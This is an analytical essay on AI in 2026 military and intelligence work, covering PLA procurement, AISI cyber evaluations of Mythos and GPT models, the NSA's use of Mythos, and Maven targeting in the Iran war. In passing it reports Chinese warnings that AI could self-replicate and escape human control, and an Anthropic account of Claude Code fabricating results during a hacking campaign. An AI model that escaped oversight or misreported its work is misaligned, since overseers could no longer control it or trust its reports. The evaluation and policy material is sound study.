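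At its parade in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade is better evidence than a tender that the machines exist, but it doesn't show how much a drone does without its operator or how many the PLA has.

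Qi writes that AI is already widely integrated into both countries' weapons and support systems at the tactical level, but he gives no Chinese examples. His view deserves some weight because he follows the subject closely, but it could mean anything from image-recognition software on a few ships to an army transformed by AI. The public record shows fairly clearly what the PLA wants, but little about what it could already use in a war.

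Short deadlines may still give the PLA an advantage, because an army that tries hundreds of cheap prototypes can discard the failures early. Probasco and her colleagues recommend that the United States speed up its own procurement in response. Hegseth's six-month deadline for first demonstrations is based on similar reasoning.

### Official warnings about AI

While the PLA has been buying AI, Chinese regulators have been warning that people could lose control of it. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China stated that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A second version a year later added that AI could suddenly become much more intelligent. In the newest version, regulators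 warn that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines saying that users should keep the final say over an AI agent's decisions, and in July Xi said AI should "always remain under human control".

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of China's economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle. ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) reports that developers will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden, the government plans transition periods and "sandboxes" in which companies can experiment under supervision. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still has no single national law on AI.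 The agency had made a similar promise in July, according to IT Home's *NDRC Will Speed Up Legislation on the AI Law* (2026), so the November announcement mostly repeated existing policy. The measures Wang described are for companies, and ifeng's report mentions none for the armed forces.

The strongest warning appeared in Qiushi on 16 November. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the warning on its website eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

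Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Thibodeau, who reports his assessment in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qing does not call for slower development. But the Party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, and an editor there would be unlikely to print and then repeat such a claim if the leadership found it absurd.

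Qing's comments on military AI are harder to reconcile with the PLA's purchases. Qing lists faster command decisions as a danger, because an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict, but faster decisions are also a main reason the PLA wants AI. Qing does not mention Chinese programmes, and blames "certain countries" for the mistrust that prevents cooperation on military AI. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons. China's leaders can therefore take the risk of losing control seriously without holding the PLA back.

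### American claims and Chinese replies

American officials mainly claim that China is investing in military AI to erode American advantages, and that the United States is ahead. The tenders are evidence that the PLA intends to erode those advantages, but much weaker evidence of how far it has succeeded. For example, American intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that China has weapons intended to target American and allied satellites. China has shown that it can destroy a satellite, but the AI-related requests about space show only that the PLA wants better ways to track and identify satellites.

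The evidence for the American lead is weaker. In September Trump said that "we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and gave this as a reason not to slow down or cooperate. The Chinese experts whom CSET studied agreed that the PLA was behind, but they were writing before the current generation of models. Zhou argues that the gap in frontier models keeps narrowing. Ding's argument implies that a lead in models would not settle which military is ahead, and there seems to be no public measure of how well either military uses them.

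Chinese writers often describe American policy much as American officials describe China's. In the same collection as Qi's essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that Washington has moved from governing innovation to "strategic competition", using export controls, investment restrictions and alliances to serve national security. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, criticizes the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

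Suspicion of American motives also shapes the Chinese response to proposals for restraint. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development, he also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that official criticism focused overwhelmingly on what Amodei had written about China, with little about slowing down. Outside the government, they found more scepticism than rejection, and some influential policy experts were interested in a slowdown.

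Qi observes that China says it will not enter an AI arms race and that American commanders have also tried to signal restraint, but that neither side is willing to look weak and each feels pressure to match the other's deployments. He thinks this is worse than a security dilemma, because neither country is content with the present balance and both hope AI will shift it in their favour. If he is right, reassurance will not be enough to stop the competition, since each side would still want the advantage even if it no longer feared the other.

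## Cyber operations: Claude Mythos and the National Security Agency

States are most likely to benefit from even a short lead over rivals in AI that finds software flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that can do this, Claude Mythos Preview. The company thought the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous for a general release, so it gave access to about 40 organisations and named only 12 of them.

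Nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the White House was negotiating to use the model within the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Within a few more days, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect secret government networks, was already using it. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" only weeks before. British intelligence also had access, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

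A state might want a model like this to break into other countries' networks, to find and fix flaws in its own, or to keep it away from rivals. These aims conflict. An agency that reports a flaw so that the maker can fix it gives up using that flaw for spying, but keeping the flaw secret leaves the agency's own country exposed.

### Why intelligence services collect software flaws

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend, such as release files. When the maker learns of one, it writes a fix, called a patch, which customers eventually install. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Zero-days are valuable to spies because they work even against a careful target that installs every patch on time.

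An intelligence service needs a steady supply of usable software flaws. A given flaw usually affects only certain versions of one product, and the service cannot know which products its next target will use. Flaws also stop being usable, because software makers find them independently, customers replace old software, and victims notice break-ins and report them. If a service finds ten usable flaws a month and each lasts two years, it will have about 240 at any time. If AI triples its discoveries to 30 a month, but defenders with similar AI cut the life of a flaw to six months, it will have only 180. Better tools could therefore leave the service with fewer usable flaws if others find and fix them quickly enough.

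The NSA has already lost control of a software flaw it kept secret. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the agency, one of which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many victims had not installed it by May, when hackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers for ransom. The attack disrupted hospitals across England.

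### The April evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In the simpler exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

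The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the office computers rather than the industrial part.

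Both networks were easy targets in important respects. AISI gave the model network access at the start, no security staff were watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

An attacker can try again after a failure, so even a success rate of 3 in 10 can make eventual success likely. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). However, the 30% estimate comes from only ten attempts, and the model's true success rate on this network could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only about 50%.

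Real attempts on the same target are not independent, because if one fails, the others may well fail too. Suppose half of all networks are impossible for the model to break into, and each attempt on the rest has a 60% chance of success. The model's average success rate is still 30%, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen network have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

Defenders can also lower the attacker's chances. Suppose the original 30% applies to every network, but each failure has an even chance of alerting a security team, which then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker planning up to ten attempts would get in about 46% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the 97% figure depends on defenders not responding. An intelligence service would still be interested, because it has many possible targets and would accept a 46% chance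 against most of them.

### How far newer models have passed it

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up within the month. It scored 71.4% on AISI's advanced expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some sceptics thought the similar scores showed that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The scores could equally mean that both models were dangerous, as AISI's later tests suggest.

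In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both simulated networks. AISI and its American counterpart tested more models in July, as reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covered a much harder network.

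| Results published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Two strongest closed models | The Last Ones | 6 and 7 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
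| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how quickly the standard rose. The Decoder reported that in the summer it had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. It failed every time on Zero Energy, while the next OpenAI models never failed in a completed run.

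AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of an invented company doing sensitive research. The designers had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier simulations, but they planted none in this one and followed many of the usual rules of good defence. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At $168 per attempt, a government could run thousands of attempts for less than the cost of one missile.

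The result still falls short of a break-in at a real company with an active security team. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also lists a setup mistake that gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, and notes that the network had automatic defences but no security team to respond. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no real users.

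The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate exercises. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the model 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If those exercises are a fair guide, models have become much better at breaking into systems but hardly any better at staying hidden, which is what an intelligence service most needs once it is inside.

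### Breaking in

The evidence that the NSA uses Mythos for attacks is thin. In June the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the arrangement, reported that the agency was using the model for offensive operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* repeats the account. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the engineers appeared to be customising the model, and that it was unclear whether they had any part in live missions.

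No public account names a target or a result. When Axios first reported the NSA's access in April, other organisations with the model were mostly searching their own systems for flaws, so access alone does not show that the NSA was attacking anyone. But breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, and it would be surprising if the agency had not used its best new tool for that work. The engineers' involvement suggests that the agency wanted the company's people as well as its software, which fits Ding's emphasis on skilled people.

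US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, has taken a more cautious approach to suppliers. In 2026 it had dedicated funding for AI for the first time, after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), it was using the money to test commercial models and build systems in which operators could swap one model for another. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, wanted them to be able to use even an open-source model made in China. Being able to switch models reduces the disruption when a supplier or regulator withdraws one.

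Cyber Command was testing different amounts of human oversight, but Novotny ruled out releasing a tool with no person supervising it. He argued that military rules already protect hospitals and schools, and that the command's task is to prove that a model follows them. Proving this could be difficult because a model that keeps to its limits in a test may behave differently on a foreign network whose layout nobody on the American side fully knows.

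In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. It also found that the model sometimes exaggerated its successes or made up results, so the hackers still had to check them. Outsiders could confirm little of this, because Anthropic published few technical details. If the account is right, the group did this before Mythos existed, and needed neither a Chinese frontier model nor special access to an American one.

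### Defending

Most of the documented results are defensive. Alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives the model to companies and other organisations so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. WinBuzzer reported that by June the project had grown to about 150 organisations and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the patch and every user has to install it.

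Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. This is a small example, but it involved a system built for actual use, unlike the simulated networks.

In the spring, the NSA had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, did not. This gap may reflect Anthropic's choices as much as government priorities, because the company chose most of the recipients. It does not by itself show that Washington cared more about attack, since the NSA also has defensive duties.

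As these models spread, an agency that uses Mythos to find a software flaw and keeps it secret for spying must assume that somebody with a similar model will find it too.

### Denying access to others

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which did modestly better than Mythos Preview in cyber tests. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models, apparently Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

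The order also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, though they may have kept earlier versions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Only a week before the order, Trump had signed Memorandum 11, which tells agencies to prevent suppliers from cutting off their AI, but this disruption came from the government itself.

Early access gives the government a less disruptive way to control the models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but companies had good reason to volunteer after Commerce forced out two of Anthropic's models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication,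 called the result a licensing system in practice.

Officials also had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). The NSA had a leading role in the testing programme. In late August, DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

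That secrecy matters because the NSA could use its month of early access to judge whether a model is safe to release, to warn software makers about flaws the model finds, or to collect those flaws for its own operations. It is unclear from public accounts which of these it may do. A company that joins to have its model's safety checked might be giving an intelligence service a month's head start on exploiting those flaws.

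### How long the lead lasts

Patching has sped up a great deal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in October alone. The centre's head, Richard Horne, said the danger comes from old vulnerabilities that people "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each of the Linux fixes could remove a flaw that an intelligence agency had collected.

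Even so, attackers may gain more from AI than defenders in the near term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital that lets an AI agent alter its live systems risks a breakdown that harms patients, whereas an attacker can usually tolerate breaking things. At the time, patching had reached record levels without a comparable rise in attacks.

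By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, partly because capable open models had become cheap. But it found nothing new in the weaknesses those attacks exploited, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Most of the victims would have been safer with basic precautions. A secret supply of zero-days gives a state its advantage against targets that have already taken those precautions.

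Rivals also catch up quickly. In July the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The strongest downloadable model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The same month, China's Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, later released it for anyone to run, according to TechInformed.

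Kimi K3 was further behind at turning known software flaws into complete attacks, a skill that matters more to an intelligence service. The best closed models did this for an average of 20 out of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 did it for none. However, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found Kimi K3's successor level with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model finished the institute's hardest network. Moonshot had made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for anyone to download in November, five months after the Commerce Department kept Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days in June.

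With a month of early access added to AISI's estimate, the NSA has a new capability for perhaps five to eight months before it is freely available. The NSA's real lead over China could be shorter, because Chinese agencies may have unreleased models and state-linked hackers have already used American models. It could also be longer, if the NSA is better at turning a model into working operations.

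A lead of a few months in models can be enough for espionage. An agency that gets into a network in May may still be there in December, long after the vendor has fixed the flaw that let it in, and it keeps any documents it has copied. None of these tests comes close to showing that a model could carry out the single, disabling cyber strike on a rival that some strategists imagine. A state that leads in models can more realistically expect a few months of easier break-ins with each generation, and the NSA has to secure access again each time a company releases a better model.

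## Targeting: the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

There is more public evidence about AI in targeting than in hacking. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets using the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting decisions. They struck 13,000 in the first 38 days. Pentagon officials call these numbers a success for AI. But by late November, the war had produced no decisive result, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into a first-day strike that killed more than 100 children at a school.

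### From drone video to a targeting system

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Contractors trained image-recognition software to pick out people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the military introduced the software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The article draws on a book about the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson.

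The first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Manson's book as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

Google, an early contractor, pulled out of the programme in 2018 after protests about its part in targeting. Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience of intelligence work, wanted the contract and took its place, so Google's departure does not seem to have held the programme back for long.

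The name Maven now covers both the image-recognition software, which marks objects in video and satellite pictures, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings drone, radar, satellite and text reports together on one screen. This lets a planner go from a detected object to a proposed strike without changing programs. The Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

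The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that usually brings dependable funding. Ding considers this kind of wide adoption more important than having the newest model. But the user count measures only how far the system has spread, and some of the 100,000 may seldom open it.

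### Which steps of the kill chain it shortens

American doctrine divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly where a target is, and "target" means deciding whether and how to attack it.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, describes how the work is divided. Maven's algorithms identify possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence. Anthropic's model Claude, which the military used in the war despite a government ban on the company, helps planners sort the information and set priorities. People then make the decision.

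Claude may not have been the only frontier model involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration acknowledged in a court case that it had used Grok, Elon Musk's AI, to enable strikes on Iran.

| Step | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search video, images, radar and text for possible targets | Judge what a detected object or building is used for |
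| Fix | Combine reports into one location | Check that the underlying records are current |
| Track | Follow movement and build up a picture of daily routines | Decide whether the activity is military |
| Target | Rank the candidates | Weigh the law and the danger to civilians, and approve or reject |
| Engage | Pass information to crews in seconds | Launch the weapon |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Establish whether the strike worked and whom it harmed |

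Detecting an object is much easier than identifying it. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third. The survivor, Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. As far as anyone has shown, the software was correct that there was a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside.

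The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force lieutenant colonel Patricia Brennan, reports large claims about speed from two commanders. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said AI had helped turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Another commander credited it with cutting the time needed to get intelligence into a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The cockpit example is about protecting aircrews from Iranian threats, a benefit that critics of AI targeting tend to leave out.

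Speeding up one step in the targeting chain speeds up the whole chain by a smaller factor. Suppose that analysis takes six hours, human review takes one hour and the missile flies for one hour, eight hours in total. If software cuts the analysis to ten seconds, that step is about 2,000 times faster, but the whole chain still takes two hours, so it is only four times faster. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at roughly 550 miles an hour however its target was chosen. The review is then the only large piece of time left to cut, so commanders who want more speed will be tempted to shorten it.

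### How much time there was for review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for one person to check, but many teams can work at once. If 50 teams worked around the clock, each would have 72 minutes per target (86.4 seconds × 50). Fifty is an assumption, because there appears to be no public figure for how many people reviewed targets. If reviewers rejected as many proposals as they approved, each team would have 36 minutes per proposal.

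The pace slowed after the first day. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day, so each of the same 50 teams would have three and a half hours per target.

Seventy-two minutes could be enough for a team to look again at the original images and ask when someone last confirmed the site's use. That check might find a mistake, but a team that only reads the summary on its screen will mostly confirm the software's output. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, calls the time available for review "exceedingly small" in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but gives no figure.

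The number of wrong targets that get through depends heavily on the quality of the review. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software proposes 13,000 targets and 2% of them, or 260, are wrong. If reviewers with enough time catch 90% of the mistakes, they miss 26, while hurried reviewers who catch only half miss 130.

The arithmetic for the first day also assumes that the military reviewed the targets on the day it struck them, which is unlikely for many of them. American analysts had kept files on possible targets in Iran for years, and planners could have approved fixed sites long before the war. They would then have had plenty of time to review each site, but it might have changed since anyone last looked at it.

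### The Minab school strike

That appears to be what happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where at least one Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. O'Connor's later account gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children.

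The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, at least nine years before the attack.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in 2019 had found that the site, which the military listed as a naval facility, was a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases had the same gap. These details come from the Russian broadcaster RT's summary of the Bloomberg article, which cited people familiar with the inquiry. The summary was reposted as *Probe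 Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026). Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, also identifies the basic problem as a record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

The evidence about AI is less specific. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarised that investigation in a newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes further than the findings it describes. No public account explains whether Maven proposed the school as a target, gave it a high priority, or only displayed an entry that planners had already approved.

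The wrong record could have led to the same strike without any AI, because a human team working from the official database would also have seen a naval facility. In 1988, long before such software existed, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people.

AI could still have contributed by leaving less time for somebody to notice the error. According to Erfan, the military relied on it for work that used to take human analysts hours. An analyst who spends hours on one site may look at a recent picture and see a wall and a schoolyard. But better use of software might have prevented the strike, since Maven's main purpose is to bring scattered information together and another American system held the correction.

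The official inquiry is most likely to settle this, but the Pentagon has kept it secret. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to Bloomberg's sources, they finished in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the missile was American, although several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed American involvement.

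### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes mistakes more or less common. Airwars tried to answer that question with Somalia, where American forces had been attacking the insurgent group al-Shabaab for years and began using Maven's software in December 2017. Airwars compared the strikes it had recorded in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the results, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

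| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from more strikes. If strikes had remained as deadly on average as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

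The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the risk had not changed.

Airwars also could not tell which strikes used AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the study, therefore concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article does not claim that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, and it names other contributing factors.

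Looser rules are the most important of these. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. They could generally attack suspected members of al-Shabaab only if the suspects threatened the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let them kill anyone they judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Brian Castner, an Amnesty International researcher, told Democracy Now! that the change had made "a huge difference".

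The new rules could explain both parts of the Airwars result, because allowing attacks on more people should produce more strikes, and accepting less certainty should produce more civilian deaths per strike. A Pentagon inquiry into a 2018 attack fits this explanation. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), investigators acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child but found that the military had followed standard procedures.

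Later years offer a rough test, because the rules changed again while the military had Maven throughout. The number of strikes in Somalia rose and fell with the rules. If the software were the main cause, strikes should have remained frequent under President Biden. American forces carried out 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump returned and loosened the rules a second time, more than under Biden, Barack Obama and George W. Bush combined. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, takes that comparison from the think tank New America. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* gives a somewhat higher count, 144 in roughly the first year of Trump's second term, which fits the same pattern.

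This does not rule out an effect from the software. Commanders with permission to strike more people need more targets, and Maven is designed to find them, so the rules and the software may have reinforced each other. The period before Maven also included nine months under the looser rules, which should have made the two periods look more alike. A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records to do this.

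### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale before the United States did in Iran. Its Gospel system mainly recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Georgia Tech article classifies both as decision-support systems, like Maven, because people make the final decisions.

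The amount of human judgment in targeting can vary enormously. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 cited intelligence officers who said that the Israeli military's Lavender system had flagged as many as 37,000 people, that about a tenth of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to strike. If the officers were right, one reviewer could check 180 names an hour, and a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. Because a human counts as being in control whether the review takes 20 seconds or 72 minutes, the public can infer very little about the risk from that label.

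The systems are also used on different problems. A naval base does not move, and a planner can check it against a photograph. It is harder to establish whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, and often no photograph could show it.

### Whether more strikes brought more success

Officials praise Maven's contribution to the Iran war highly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the 13,000 strikes in 38 days as "using AI at scale" and the result as "magic on the battlefield". Cooper said AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

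The claim about speed is credible because the number of strikes is very high and the officials' explanation of how software helped is plausible. However, nobody has published an estimate of how many strikes the same forces could have carried out without the software. The claim that AI makes strikes more precise has much weaker support. The Pentagon has published no error rate for strikes that used Maven, and Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors in his January strategy. Even a gain in precision might not protect civilians if it came with many more attacks. If software halved the share of strikes that went wrong but let a military carry out five times as many, there would still be two and a half times as many mistakes.

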